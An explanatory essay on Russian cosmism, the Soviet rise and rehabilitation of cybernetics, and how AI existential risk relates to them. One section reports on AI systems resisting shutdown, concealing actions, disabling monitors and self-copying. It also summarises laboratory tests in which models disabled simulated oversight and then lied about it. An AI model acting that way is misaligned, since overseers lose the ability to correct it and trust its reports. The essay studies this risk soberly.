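# Russian Cosmism, Soviet Cybernetics and the Reception of AI Risk in Russia

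## What are cosmism, cybernetics and AI existential risk?

Russian cosmism is a family of views that humanity should govern nature, overcome death and settle the cosmos. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. It began in the United States. The Soviet Union first condemned it, then later made it part of the official programme for building communism. Commentators often use both cosmism and cybernetics to explain how Russians see artificial intelligence (AI). AI existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, is a younger idea that reached Russia from the West.

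Control, immortality and machine minds are themes that connect these subjects. Cosmists wanted people to control the weather and eventually death, Soviet cyberneticians hoped to control an economy with computers, and people who worry about AI doubt that anyone will be able to control it. The cosmists' interest in immortality links them to present-day enthusiasts for life extension. Soviet writers argued about machine minds from the 1950s onward.

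### Cosmism and transhumanism

In his 2021 *Cosmism* entry for the online encyclopedia Filosofia, Mikhail Epstein calls cosmism a philosophy of "active evolutionism". On this view, the human mind can and must change the laws of nature. This obligation sets cosmism apart from ordinary optimism about technology.

Most accounts name three central figures of cosmism. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a librarian and religious thinker, held that all the living shared a "common task" of resurrecting all the dead through science and labour. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher, worked out the theory of rocket flight but wrote more about philosophy than about rocketry. Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist, held that human thought was becoming a force that reshapes the whole biosphere, a stage he called the noosphere.

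Cosmism is a loose grouping. The art journal e-flux divides it into a natural-scientific branch, which includes the geochemist Vernadsky, and a religious-philosophical branch, which includes Orthodox thinkers such as Sergei Bulgakov and Pavel Florensky. A claim about what cosmism teaches may therefore be true of one branch but not the other.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined it in an FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association as a movement for "fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason", especially by eliminating ageing and expanding people's mental and physical capacities. Immortalism is the narrower view that ending death is a practical aim to pursue now.

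These aims overlap with Fedorov's, but the ethics differ. Fedorov believed that everyone had a duty to their ancestors to resurrect them, whereas Bostrom describes a world in which each person may choose whether to be enhanced. Bostrom also warns that some of the technologies transhumanists hope for could threaten humanity's survival, and he includes preventing such disasters in the transhumanist programme. Transhumanism thus combined hope for advanced technology with fear of it well before today's AI systems existed.

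### Cybernetics and feedback

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" in 1947 from the Greek for "steersman", as the historian Benjamin Peters recounts in *Betrothal and Betrayal* (2008). Wiener published his book *Cybernetics* in 1948. The key idea of cybernetics is control by feedback.

A household thermostat is the standard example of feedback. It measures the temperature of the room and compares it with the setting on the dial. If the room is too cold, the thermostat turns the heating on, then keeps measuring and turns the heating off when the room reaches the setting. The result of each action determines the next one. Nobody has to predict how cold the night will be or whether someone will leave a window open, because the loop corrects for both.

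Cyberneticians went much further, claiming that control and communication work in fundamentally the same way in living things, machines and societies, as the historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). On this view, a body that sweats when it overheats and a factory that cuts output when its warehouse fills up both work like a thermostat. If that is right, a brain may be a control system that engineers could copy, and an economy may be one that a computer could run. The idea about brains conflicted with dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, which held that thought is a product of matter and society but is more than a mechanism. The idea about economies appealed to a state that already tried to plan its whole economy.

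### The argument that AI could end human control

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures called for a ban on research that could lead to it (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, organised the petition. It drew more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The signatories want the ban to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed "safely and controllably".

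Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. It differs from control. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that people might also keep an unaligned system in check if their safeguards were good enough. The case for AI existential risk is that both could fail together. It runs in five steps:

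1. Capable AI systems pursue goals. Developers build agents, systems that plan and act over many steps, because an agent can do more work than a program that answers one question at a time.
2. The goals may not be the ones that anyone intended. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can draw the wrong lesson from the rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the research, gives an example: researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.
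3. Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A system that schedules freight delivers nothing once somebody switches it off, and extra computing power helps it whatever the cargo. The same holds for almost any other goal, so the system needs no fear of death to resist an off switch. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
4. People may be unable to correct a system that is more capable than they are. Such a system could conceal its actions, disable the tools that monitor it or copy itself to computers beyond its owners' reach.
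5. If the system's goals conflict with human interests at that point, humanity could lose control of its future for good, or die out.

A thermostat with the wrong setting is harmless because anyone can turn the dial. The argument for AI existential risk concerns a machine that is able to stop people from changing its settings, and for which doing so is a useful step towards its goal. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was among the early figures in computing who raised concerns of this kind, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

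Some experts reject the conclusion because they think AI systems will never develop the abilities it requires. Others expect monitoring to find and stop dangerous behaviour before people lose control of the systems.

Experiments support some steps of the argument better than others. The moved-coin experiment is direct evidence for the second step, though it comes from a simple game. For the fourth step, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about what they had done. The experimenters had told those models to reach their goal "at all costs", so the tests are better evidence of what a model can do under pressure than of what it would do in ordinary use.

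Uuk and colleagues graded this kind of evidence across 19 studies and eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality rather than a probability. The evidence for deception was the broadest. The two available studies on whether models can copy themselves to new machines had conflicting results. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real-world use, and researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours both realistically and responsibly.

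The modest verdict carries some weight because three of the six authors list the Future of Life Institute among their affiliations, and their sample probably favoured striking results. However, the review covers models only up to mid-2025, and AI has advanced since. The two reviews also disagree about situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, which is one part of this ability. Uuk and colleagues find that the evidence on the wider ability leans against it, partly because existing tests cannot separate self-knowledge from memorised text.

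### A short timeline

Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, divides the Soviet history of cybernetics into rejection (1948–53), rehabilitation (1955–59) and open adoption (1959–64), after which the state absorbed it into its routine language of management. Gerovitch (2002), in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, judges the outcome more harshly, describing a movement for radical reform that had become a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s. Cosmism never gained this official acceptance. Soviet publishers did not print Fedorov's works, and the state sent some of the thinkers he had influenced to the camps and shot others, as e-flux's *No Man's Space* recounts.

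| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1903 | Nikolai Fedorov dies. |
| 1917 | The Bolsheviks take power in the October Revolution. |
| 1929–1937 | The Soviet state imprisons or shoots several thinkers whom Fedorov had influenced, Florensky among them. |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* in the United States. |
| 1950 | The Soviet press begins its campaign against cybernetics. |
| 1955 | *Problems of Philosophy*, a journal that had attacked cybernetics, prints a defence of it. |
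| 1961 | The Communist Party's programme names cybernetics as crucial to the construction of communism. |
| Late 1960s and 1970s | Soviet intellectuals begin to group Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky together as "Russian cosmists". |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union collapses. |
| Early 2000s | Enthusiasts form the first Russian transhumanist groups. |
| 2026 | Loss of control over AI is a matter for regulators: the European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists it among four systemic risks that they must assess. |

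### Two traps in the names

Much of Soviet cybernetics took place in Kyiv rather than in Russia, as Napolitano (2021) shows in *Ukraine*. Sergei Lebedev completed the MESM, the first Soviet computer, there in 1950. A computing centre that opened in the city in 1957 grew into an Institute of Cybernetics, which employed 6,500 people when the Soviet Union fell.

The institute's best-known figure, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, came from Rostov in southern Russia but made his career in Kyiv, where he planned OGAS, a nationwide computer network to manage the Soviet economy. The state never built it. Glushkov also edited an encyclopedia of cybernetics, published first in Ukrainian in 1973 and then in Russian in 1974. In an interview published in 1964, Wiener also listed institutes outside Russia in Yerevan, Tbilisi, Samarkand and Tashkent. Ukrainians have at least as good a claim to the legacy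 of Soviet cybernetics as Russians do, and showing that it influenced Russian views of AI requires evidence from Russia itself.

The label "cosmism" is misleading in a different way, because it came after the people it describes. The Theosophical Society's *Navigating Spaceship Earth* names four leading cosmists, and the last surviving one, Alexander Chizhevsky, who studied the Sun's influence on human behaviour, died in 1964. According to Aleksandrov's *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*, participants in readings held in Tsiolkovsky's memory first identified the group only in the late 1960s. Nikolai Gavryushin used "Russian cosmism" in the title of a 1972 paper, and in 1978 the literary scholar Svetlana Semenova presented Fedorov as its founder in an encyclopedia entry. Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*,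 likewise places the emergence of "so-called" Russian cosmism in the 1970s. Tsiolkovsky did call himself a "biocosmist", but that does not make him a member of a school headed by Fedorov.

The late date matters because a shared label suggests shared beliefs. Aleksandrov argues that Tsiolkovsky, Chizhevsky and Vernadsky never accepted Fedorov's doctrine of resurrection, and that Fedorov's modern followers use the broader label to promote their own religious ideas. Epstein, by contrast, writes in Filosofia that Tsiolkovsky considered himself Fedorov's disciple, but grants that the two disagreed about death. Tsiolkovsky thought every atom was already immortal, so he saw no need for a project to abolish death. Scholars still dispute whether these thinkers form a real tradition, so it is safer to credit each idea to the person who held it than to "the cosmists" as a group.

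## What did Fedorov and the other cosmists want humanity to control?

Nikolai Fedorov wanted humanity to control everything in nature, including the paths of the planets and the composition of matter. "Our task is to assume control over everything that nature now controls," he wrote, in a passage that Sarah Young (2013) quotes in *Russian Thought lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the utopia of the resurrected*. Later scholars grouped him with writers who had other aims. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wanted to rid the universe of suffering, the Biocosmists of the 1920s wanted immortality and free movement through space, and Alexander Bogdanov wanted a single science of organisation. Vladimir Vernadsky mostly described a growth in human power that he believed had already begun.

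Fedorov published almost nothing. After his death, two disciples, Vladimir Kozhevnikov and Nikolai Peterson, assembled *The Philosophy of the Common Task* from his notes and letters and issued it in two volumes in 1907 and 1913. They marked the first volume "Not to be sold" because Fedorov disapproved of copyright. Medzibrodszky (2014), in *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History*, warns that the two disciples edited heavily and may have changed the meaning of some texts.

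### The argument for raising the dead

Fedorov began by denying that death is inevitable. He pointed out that the belief in its inevitability is only a generalisation from past deaths. He thought people could end death by removing its causes, mainly hunger and disease. Both, he argued, come from human dependence on nature, which he called blind because it destroys without intending to.

This reasoning shows at most that death is not logically necessary. It leaves open whether people can remove all its causes, but Fedorov was confident that science could make this possible. When a volcano devastated the island of Martinique in 1902, he blamed the deaths on scientists' incomplete knowledge of eruptions. The historian Andrzej Walicki, whom Young quotes, saw in him "an almost magical belief" in the human ability to master nature.

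Fedorov called the remedy the regulation of nature, meaning the conscious direction of blind natural forces. He thought that nature becomes conscious in human beings, so when people regulate nature, nature regulates itself through them. No individual could do this alone, and Medzibrodszky quotes him describing a circle in which people cannot regulate nature while they are divided, and are divided because they have no common task. He expected death to break the circle, since everyone loses parents and everyone dies.

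Fedorov's moral argument uses both senses of the Russian word *dolg*, "debt" and "duty". He reasoned that people receive life from their parents without earning it, as their parents did before them. Having children passes the debt on without repaying it, and the only full repayment is to give life back to the people who gave it. A medicine that made everyone now living immortal would therefore leave the debt unpaid.

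Fedorov objected to waiting for the resurrection that Christians expected. Russian has two similar words, *voskresenie* for rising from the dead and *voskreshenie* for raising someone else, and Fedorov built his teaching on the second. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov took Christ's raising of Lazarus as his model because people could be called on to repeat it, whereas Christ's own resurrection remained a mystery.

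Fedorov wanted to resurrect the dead by scientific means. He held that all matter is the dust of ancestors, and that some of their particles had spread across the solar system and perhaps further. Researchers would find these particles and rebuild bodies from them. He thought existing science had started collecting but stopped short. In *The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship*, he complains that museums gather dried plants, stuffed animals and skeletons, and that scholars then restore the past only in thought. He calls this a dead or imaginary resurrection.

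Fedorov wanted people to travel to other worlds to recover the particles of their ancestors. They would then settle the resurrected there, in bodies remade to survive the conditions, because the Earth would be too small if every generation lived at once and nobody died. He also wanted to steer the Earth. Farmers had once believed that they helped the Sun to return each spring, and Fedorov hoped that astronomy after Copernicus would lead them from this imaginary control of the Sun to real control of the Earth's motion.

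### Artillery against drought

Fedorov's most practical example of regulation came from the drought of 1891, which ruined the harvest across much of Russia's grain belt and caused a famine that lasted into 1892. Also in 1891, Robert St. George Dyrenforth tried to end a drought in Texas with explosives. Distillations' *Manufacturing the Weather* (2010) traces hopes of making rain to the American meteorologist James Espy, who worked out in the 1830s that heated air rises, cools and drops its moisture as rain. He thought huge fires might start this process. Dyrenforth relied on the cruder popular belief that rain follows battles.

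News of the American trials reached Fedorov while Russians were facing famine and rumours of war, and he saw a way to deal with both. Armies already had explosives, guns and disciplined men stationed across whole countries, so they could carry out experiments on the atmosphere that no laboratory could attempt. Conscription would then train the entire male population to study nature. Weather crosses borders, so other countries' armies would have to join in, and they would use their weapons to secure the harvest instead of fighting. Fedorov also revived a proposal by Vasily Karazin, an early nineteenth-century inventor, to raise lightning conductors on balloons and draw electricity from the clouds.

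Fedorov thought city people were wrong to see hunger as a problem of distribution. He observed that nobody can divide 100 pounds of bread among 100 people so that each gets two pounds. But distribution mattered too. In *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) stress that colonial rule and capitalism made the droughts of the period far more deadly, and Russia itself kept exporting rye until August 1891.

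Fedorov's plan to make rain with explosions would have failed, because explosions do not make rain. It also rested on the doubtful political assumption that people who faced nature together would want the same things from it. Rain that saves one district's wheat may flood another's hay, and somebody would have to decide where it fell.

### A duty that puts the past first

Fedorov rejected the usual wish to live forever for oneself, and he also rejected self-sacrifice. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* quotes his formula: "Not for oneself and not for others, but with everyone and for everyone." He included sinners. He read the Last Judgement as a conditional threat, like Jonah's prophecy that God would destroy Nineveh, a city God spared when it repented. Fedorov believed that if humanity raised the dead itself, nobody would go to hell.

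Fedorov rejected progress, as his contemporaries understood it, on the same principle. He argued that each generation considers itself superior to the one before and enjoys what earlier people suffered to produce. In Chepurin and Dubilet's translation, he wrote that progress "makes fathers and ancestors defendants" and their descendants the judges. He called it "true hell" and said the truly human task was to lead its victims out.

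This also separated him from the socialists, although he shared their view that industry had driven peasants off the land. A just society that arrived in a hundred years would do nothing for those who had died building it. 4Columns' *Russian Cosmism* describes this as the main difference between cosmism and Marxism, which could promise freedom only to the living. Fedorov's present-day admirers in the life-extension movement often keep the goal of immortality but abandon the obligation to the dead.

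### Consent, identity and compulsion

Fedorov did not resolve a problem with his comparison to debt. A creditor can normally cancel a debt, but the dead cannot. Some of them wanted to die, and many believers hoped for heaven rather than a second life on another planet. A defender of Fedorov could reply that nobody consents to being born either, and that the resurrected could at least give their opinion afterwards. But in a world without death, those who wanted to decline their new life would be unable to. Fedorov's premise that life is good and death is evil does not allow for such a wish.

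It is also unclear who would come back. As matter circulates, the same atom may have belonged to a medieval peasant and later to a soldier. They cannot both have it back, and Fedorov's claim that all matter is ancestral dust makes this problem worse. If a substitute atom will do, the arrangement of the body matters more than its particles, and there is much less reason to search the solar system for them. Scientists who knew the arrangement could also build the same person twice, and each copy would have an equal claim to be the ancestor. A descendant who had made only a good likeness would not have fulfilled their duty to the dead.

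Fedorov's texts contain support for both voluntary participation and compulsion. In a passage in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov on Resurrection*, he calls work on the common task "the duty of all, without exception", but adds that only love can make a duty welcome. He describes the ideal union as a family held together by inner feeling, without outside force, and Chepurin and Dubilet quote his view that a society which needs surveillance and punishment has not grown up. Yet he believed that only a Russian Orthodox autocrat could lead humanity to the goal, and he dismissed constitutions as a choice of immaturity.

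Fedorov left little room for a person who understood the task and refused it. If people become adults only by taking part, refusing can only be childish, and no one has to answer a child's reasons. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov places Fedorov partly among the forerunners of Stalinism. Chepurin and Dubilet disagree, because Fedorov refused to put the living first or to sacrifice one generation for another. That is a good reply to the charge that he would have sacrificed lives for a better future, but his position still gives no protection to living people who refuse the task.

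Fedorov also understood kinship as a bond between fathers and sons. He wanted resurrection to replace birth, and he blamed industry on men's competition for women.

Churchmen objected to Fedorov's teaching for a different reason. In 1913–14 the theologian S. A. Golovanenko argued in the journal of the Moscow Theological Academy that it had no place for the transcendent. Peterson defended Fedorov, his teacher, and readers have disagreed ever since about whether the common task completes Christianity or replaces it.

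### Tsiolkovsky and the happiness of atoms

Tsiolkovsky's reason for controlling nature was his belief that every atom can feel, and it had little to do with ancestors. In *Social Order* (2021 edition), he argues in one chapter that the world contains only "spirits" with a potential for life, and in another that rational beings make laws on behalf of all spirits. By a spirit he meant something close to an atom. He thought that an atom feels almost nothing in a stone but shares an animal's joys and pains when it is in the brain. In his view, when the animal dies, the atom returns to feeling almost nothing and doesn't notice time passing until it joins another living body, so it experiences one life directly after another.

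He concluded from this that everyone has a selfish interest in making all life in the universe happy, because a person's atoms may later enter any creature anywhere. He saw settling space as part of the way to do this. The 2021 edition of Tsiolkovsky's *Mirages of the Future Social Order* lists his aims as endless human development, survival after the Earth's resources run out and the Sun cools, and the mastery of space. ArtReview's *Russian Cosmism* (2018) says he wanted room in space for all the resurrected, but that was Fedorov's reason, and Tsiolkovsky saw no need to resurrect anyone. *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (Siddiqi, 2016) describes a large and often popular literature in English that attributes Soviet space achievements to cosmism rather than to the Bolsheviks' interest in technology.

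Tsiolkovsky also wanted to remove lives that he judged imperfect. In his philosophical pamphlets of the 1920s, advanced beings travel between planets, painlessly end the primitive life they find and replace it with their own descendants. He considered this merciful, because evolution reaches intelligence only through ages of suffering. The advanced beings spare a few planets, including the Earth, hoping that something new will develop there. He expected people on Earth to treat wild animals the same way, and to stop criminals and the disabled from having children.

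Tsiolkovsky's proposal is eugenics on the scale of the universe, and it follows from his theory of atoms. If atoms are what matter, killing an animal painlessly does no harm, because its atoms will soon have a better life in a better body. The individual creature has no claim of its own. Fedorov would have found this monstrous, because he thought each of the dead was irreplaceable. It is also hard to see why a person should regard an atom's future as his or her own, since no memory would pass from one life to the next even if atoms could feel. And Tsiolkovsky had no fair way to decide who counts as imperfect.

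### Vernadsky's noosphere

Vernadsky, a geochemist, had shown how living things move chemical elements around the Earth's surface, and he concluded that human beings were now doing so on a geological scale. He called this new stage in the Earth's history the "noosphere", from the Greek for "mind". He took the word from the French philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who introduced it in the 1920s after Vernadsky had lectured in Paris.

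His examples were iron and aluminium. Metallic iron is rare in nature, but industry had made billions of tons of it. Metallic aluminium hardly exists in nature, but factories could produce it in any quantity. He also predicted that chemists would one day make food directly from minerals, air and energy, freeing humanity from its dependence on plants and animals.

Gacheva (2019), in *Russian Cosmism in Ideas and Persons*, groups Vernadsky's noosphere with Fedorov's regulation of nature as leading ideas of one movement. The two ideas are similar, but Fedorov told people what they ought to do, while Vernadsky described what he believed was happening, and his account had no place for resurrection. Vernadsky later became hopeful, and in the 1940s he wrote as if the growing reach of human activity also meant that reason increasingly guided it. But human activity can expand without being guided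 by reason, as pollution shows. Vernadsky had recognized the danger in 1922, when he predicted that people would gain control of atomic energy and asked whether they would use it for good or destroy themselves. The mathematician Nikita Moiseev later built on the idea of the noosphere in his own warnings.

### The Biocosmists and Muravyov

After the 1917 revolution, a group of anarchists turned immortality into a political demand. The poet Alexander Svyatogor founded the Biocosmists. In their 1922 manifesto, as quoted by ArtReview, they proclaimed two "essential and real rights of man": the right to exist, which covered immortality, resurrection and rejuvenation, and the freedom to move in cosmic space. In another statement, according to New Lines Magazine, they called death "logically absurd, ethically impermissible and aesthetically ugly". They also blamed death for private property and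 for hostility between classes and nations.

Fedorov had spoken of a duty, but the Biocosmists claimed a right, which a person may choose not to use, so they largely avoided the problem of compulsion. They also gave resurrection a lower priority. Svyatogor ranked it third, after personal immortality and space travel, and thought Fedorov too attached to the church and the past. But a right to live forever means nothing unless somebody has a duty to provide the means, and the manifesto did not specify who had that duty.

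The philosopher Valerian Muravyov stayed closer to Fedorov. In a 1924 book on mastering time, he argued that time does not exist apart from the changes things undergo. In his view, a thing is a set of elements in a certain arrangement, so people who restore the arrangement undo the change and reverse time in that small region. Chemists already do this when they split water into hydrogen and oxygen and then recombine them. Muravyov thought that a society which organised its labour scientifically could extend this power from water to living beings, and finally to the dead.

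The water example leaves out the main difficulty with recreating a person, which is whether the same person has returned. A chemist need not ask this about water, because any sample is as good as another. Muravyov's theory has an advantage over Fedorov's, because it doesn't require finding the original particles, but it makes the problem of duplicates unavoidable. Muravyov had little time to develop his theory. According to e-flux, the Soviet state sent him to the camps in 1929.

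### Bogdanov's science of organisation

Bogdanov (1873–1928) was a physician, an economist and a leading Bolshevik until he lost a struggle with Lenin. Although he was not a disciple of Fedorov, anthologists include him among the cosmists, mainly because of his experiments with blood. He hoped that exchanges between young and old would renew the body. According to 4Columns, he died after exchanging blood with a sick student, who survived.

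Bogdanov's link with cybernetics is a different work, *Tektology*, which he published in parts between 1913 and 1922. The title comes from the Greek for "builder". He argued that every human activity organises materials, people or ideas, and that nature organises things too. The same patterns should therefore appear in a cell, an army and a theory, and one science could study them all.

One of Bogdanov's laws is that any system's stability depends on its least resistant part, just as a chain breaks at its weakest point. In an economy, extra steel is useless if there is too little coal to work it, so planners must begin with the scarcest input. More than twenty years before Norbert Wiener's book, Bogdanov also described a form of feedback he called a bi-regulator, in which two parts of a system regulate each other and no outside regulator is needed. In a steam engine with a governor, for example,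 the engine's speed controls the supply of steam, which in turn controls the speed.

His science-fiction novel *Red Star* (1908) applies a similar idea to a whole society. On a communist Mars, a statistical institute counts stocks and working hours and announces where labour is short. People choose whether to move there, and the institute then updates its figures.

There is a strong case that Bogdanov anticipated ideas in cybernetics. He looked for common laws across machines, organisms and societies, and he understood self-regulation, but he lacked the mathematics and had nothing like the theory of messages, noise and prediction on which Wiener built. There is little to suggest that cybernetics came from him. A German translation of *Tektology* appeared in the 1920s, but there is no evidence that Wiener used it. In the Soviet Union, Lenin's hostility had put Bogdanov's philosophy out of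 favour, and scholars noticed its resemblance to cybernetics only after cybernetics had arrived from abroad.

### What the cosmists said about machine minds

Fedorov and the other cosmists wrote almost nothing about machine minds, in the sense of devices that think and set their own goals. This is partly because no such devices existed, but the cosmists readily discussed other things that did not exist. Fedorov, for example, planned the return of everyone who had ever lived, and his plan had no role for an artificial thinker.

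Fedorov wanted people to govern nature themselves. A quotation in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Fedorov; Humans Were Created To Be The Heavenly Powers* describes human beings as replacements for the fallen angels and as God's instruments "for governing the Universe". Fedorov thought the blind forces of nature lacked a guiding reason, which a united humanity would supply. Handing this work to a machine would have defeated his purpose, since he wanted people to become brothers by doing it together. He also dismissed much of what factories made as toys.

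Tsiolkovsky came nearer, in theory, to the idea of a machine that feels. He regarded the universe as one enormous mechanism and held that all matter responds to its surroundings to some degree. He even remarked that thermometers and barometers are more responsive than any human being. Nothing in this view ruled out feeling in a machine. But he used it to argue that atoms feel, and when he imagined the rulers of the cosmos, he pictured perfected living creatures, some of which could live in empty space on sunlight alone.

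Muravyov imagined people deliberately designing and producing their successors instead of leaving this to birth. The successors would be artificial in origin but still people. Bogdanov is the best exception when it comes to machines, since he expected industry to move from automatic machines to self-regulating ones, leaving the worker with the tasks of an engineer. But these machines would only control a process, without choosing any aims.

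Fedorov repeatedly warned, in George Young's summary for New Lines Magazine, that technical advance without moral advance could end only in disaster. He had in mind armies that turned every invention into a weapon and industries that used up the Earth to keep the living comfortable. He attributed both dangers to divided people with the wrong purpose, and he expected the dangers to disappear once people shared the right one.

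## Why did the Soviet Union condemn cybernetics and then try to run its economy with it?

Soviet journalists condemned cybernetics mainly because it was American. Within a few years the Communist Party adopted it, because the armed forces needed computers and because reformers hoped to plan the economy precisely and without Stalin's violence. Neither decision was based on a close reading of Norbert Wiener's work. The plans to run the economy with cybernetics were serious, but the government never gave them enough money, machines or power over the ministries.

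### A campaign that grew by copying

In January 1950 *Time* magazine put an early American computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover and asked "Can Man Build a Superman?" Soviet journalists were short of anti-American material, and in May Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, used the cover to attack "thinking machines". He wrote that capitalists dreamed of replacing class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots. Gerovitch shows in *Nautilus* that everything Agapov knew about cybernetics came from that one issue of *Time*.

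Other writers took Agapov's article for a signal from above. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii wrote two more attacks, and he had not read Wiener either. *Cybernetics* was hard to get because Soviet libraries had withdrawn it after Agapov's article. Wiener was criticising capitalism when he warned that computers were "bound to devalue the human brain", as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. Iaroshevskii presented this warning as a plan, and claimed that cyberneticians concluded from it that most of humanity must be exterminated.

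Philosophers then accused cybernetics of two opposite errors, idealism and mechanism. Idealism, in Soviet usage, meant treating something other than matter as fundamental, and critics found it in Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy. Mechanism meant reducing life and thought to machinery, and they found it in his comparison of the brain with a computer. A writer who signed himself "Materialist" joined the two charges in 1953, calling cybernetics "mechanicism turning into idealism". The charges can be consistent, because someone who believes that thinking is only the manipulation of signs makes it mechanical and also separates it from the living brain.

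The political charges were harder to reconcile with one another. Critics called cybernetics a pseudoscience but also a working tool for building automatic weapons. In 1954 a standard philosophical dictionary said both that cybernetics turned workers into extensions of the machine and that it was meant to replace them with machines.

Peters writes that there is no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and cites a Soviet information theorist's recollection that the critics worked with indifference and even fatigue. *Literary Gazette* and its imitators needed little instruction. Each critic borrowed from the last and added something worse. *History of cybernetics*, a website that collects Gerovitch's summaries of his own research, compares the campaign to "Russian scandal", a party game in which a story changes as players whisper it to one another.

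### Secret computers and safer words

In the same month as the *Time* cover, the Soviet government issued a secret decree that set two teams to work on large electronic computers. The Academy of Sciences built one, the BESM, and a machine-building ministry built the other, the Strela. The ministry later produced seven Strelas, which engineers used to design the hydrogen bomb and simulate nuclear strikes.

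Scientists therefore had two incompatible orders, which Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, sums up in the slogans of the time: "overtake and surpass" Western science, and "criticize and destroy" it. The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov offered a way to obey both by separating a theory's objective content, which was the same in every country, from its philosophical interpretation, which depended on the society around it. Computer specialists applied this division to their own field and kept working on computers without defending cybernetics from its critics.

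Soviet critics of cybernetics praised computers for sparing people tedious calculation and objected only to comparisons between machines and minds or societies. To avoid such comparisons, specialists said "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information", and they renamed information theory "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise". Even the term "logical operations" was risky, because it might suggest that a machine could think.

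Some computer builders joined the attacks on cybernetics. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in hospital in January 1982, Glushkov recalls that Sergei Lebedev and his colleague Shkabara wrote an article against it, arguing that because they designed computers, they knew what a computer could not do. Shkabara became a zealous supporter of cybernetics when it began to gain acceptance. Glushkov had forced her out of his institute and plainly disliked her, but The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* also describes her and other builders denouncing Wiener in print while using his ideas.

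It was safer for specialists to agree that computers were only calculating machines, but doing so meant giving up the idea of using them to model living things or societies. The military took most of the available machine time anyway. In 1952 and 1953, mathematicians working on nuclear weapons and missiles made long trips from Moscow to Kyiv to use Lebedev's small MESM computer.

### How three mathematicians reversed the verdict

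The reversal began in 1952, when Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer looking into military uses of computers, found a design bureau's only copy of *Cybernetics* in its secret library. He decided that cybernetics was "a serious, important science" and told his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. The two wrote an article and then recruited Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme, to protect it with his name.

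The editors of *Problems of Philosophy* agreed to print the article if the party allowed it. Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov that the attitude to cybernetics had to change but could not do so overnight, and advised them to give public talks first. Kitov and Lyapunov lectured through 1953 and 1954, and Stalin died in the meantime. The article appeared in August 1955 as "The Main Features of Cybernetics".

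The paper quoted Wiener directly only once, using a remark that critics had cited as proof of his idealism. They had used only the first half, that information is neither matter nor energy. The paper restored the second half, that a materialism unable to accept this could not survive, so the remark now read as advice to materialists. The paper also turned the critics' suspicions around, suggesting that enemies abroad might have spread the hostile view of cybernetics to slow down Soviet research. Peters doubts that this suggestion was sincere.

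The second article in the same issue was by Ernest Kolman, a party philosopher whose victims called him the "dark angel" for his long record of denouncing mathematicians. In a lecture the year before, he had argued that the West would not pay for institutes, congresses and journals merely to discredit Soviet psychology, since cheaper propaganda was available. The argument is weak, because governments do waste money on bad science, but it was politically safe, since it let a loyal communist recommend an American idea as a way of keeping up with America.

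Gerovitch thinks the three mathematicians didn't try to reconcile cybernetics with dialectical materialism and held that whatever works must be ideologically correct. Peters, by contrast, thinks they used the quotation to present Wiener as a materialist in the Soviet sense. Both seem right, since the mathematicians made a practical case for cybernetics and used the quotation to protect it from ideological criticism.

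### The language of reform becomes official

In 1959 the Academy of Sciences created a Council for Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral. In October 1961, as the party met to adopt its new programme, the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. A year later Berg said that computers, which newspapers called "machines of communism", would "solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control".

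The new name protected sciences that had suffered under Stalin. Geneticists worked on "biological cybernetics", structural linguists on "cybernetic linguistics" and mathematical economists on "economic cybernetics". Lawyers hoped for a "judicial cybernetics" as exact as physics. In July 1962 Berg proposed reorganising the council to cover "practically all of Soviet science", a plan that many of its researchers received coldly, according to *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*. The biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky came to use "cybernetics" to mean a mess, and when he put a letter in the wrong envelope he called it "a complete cybernetics".

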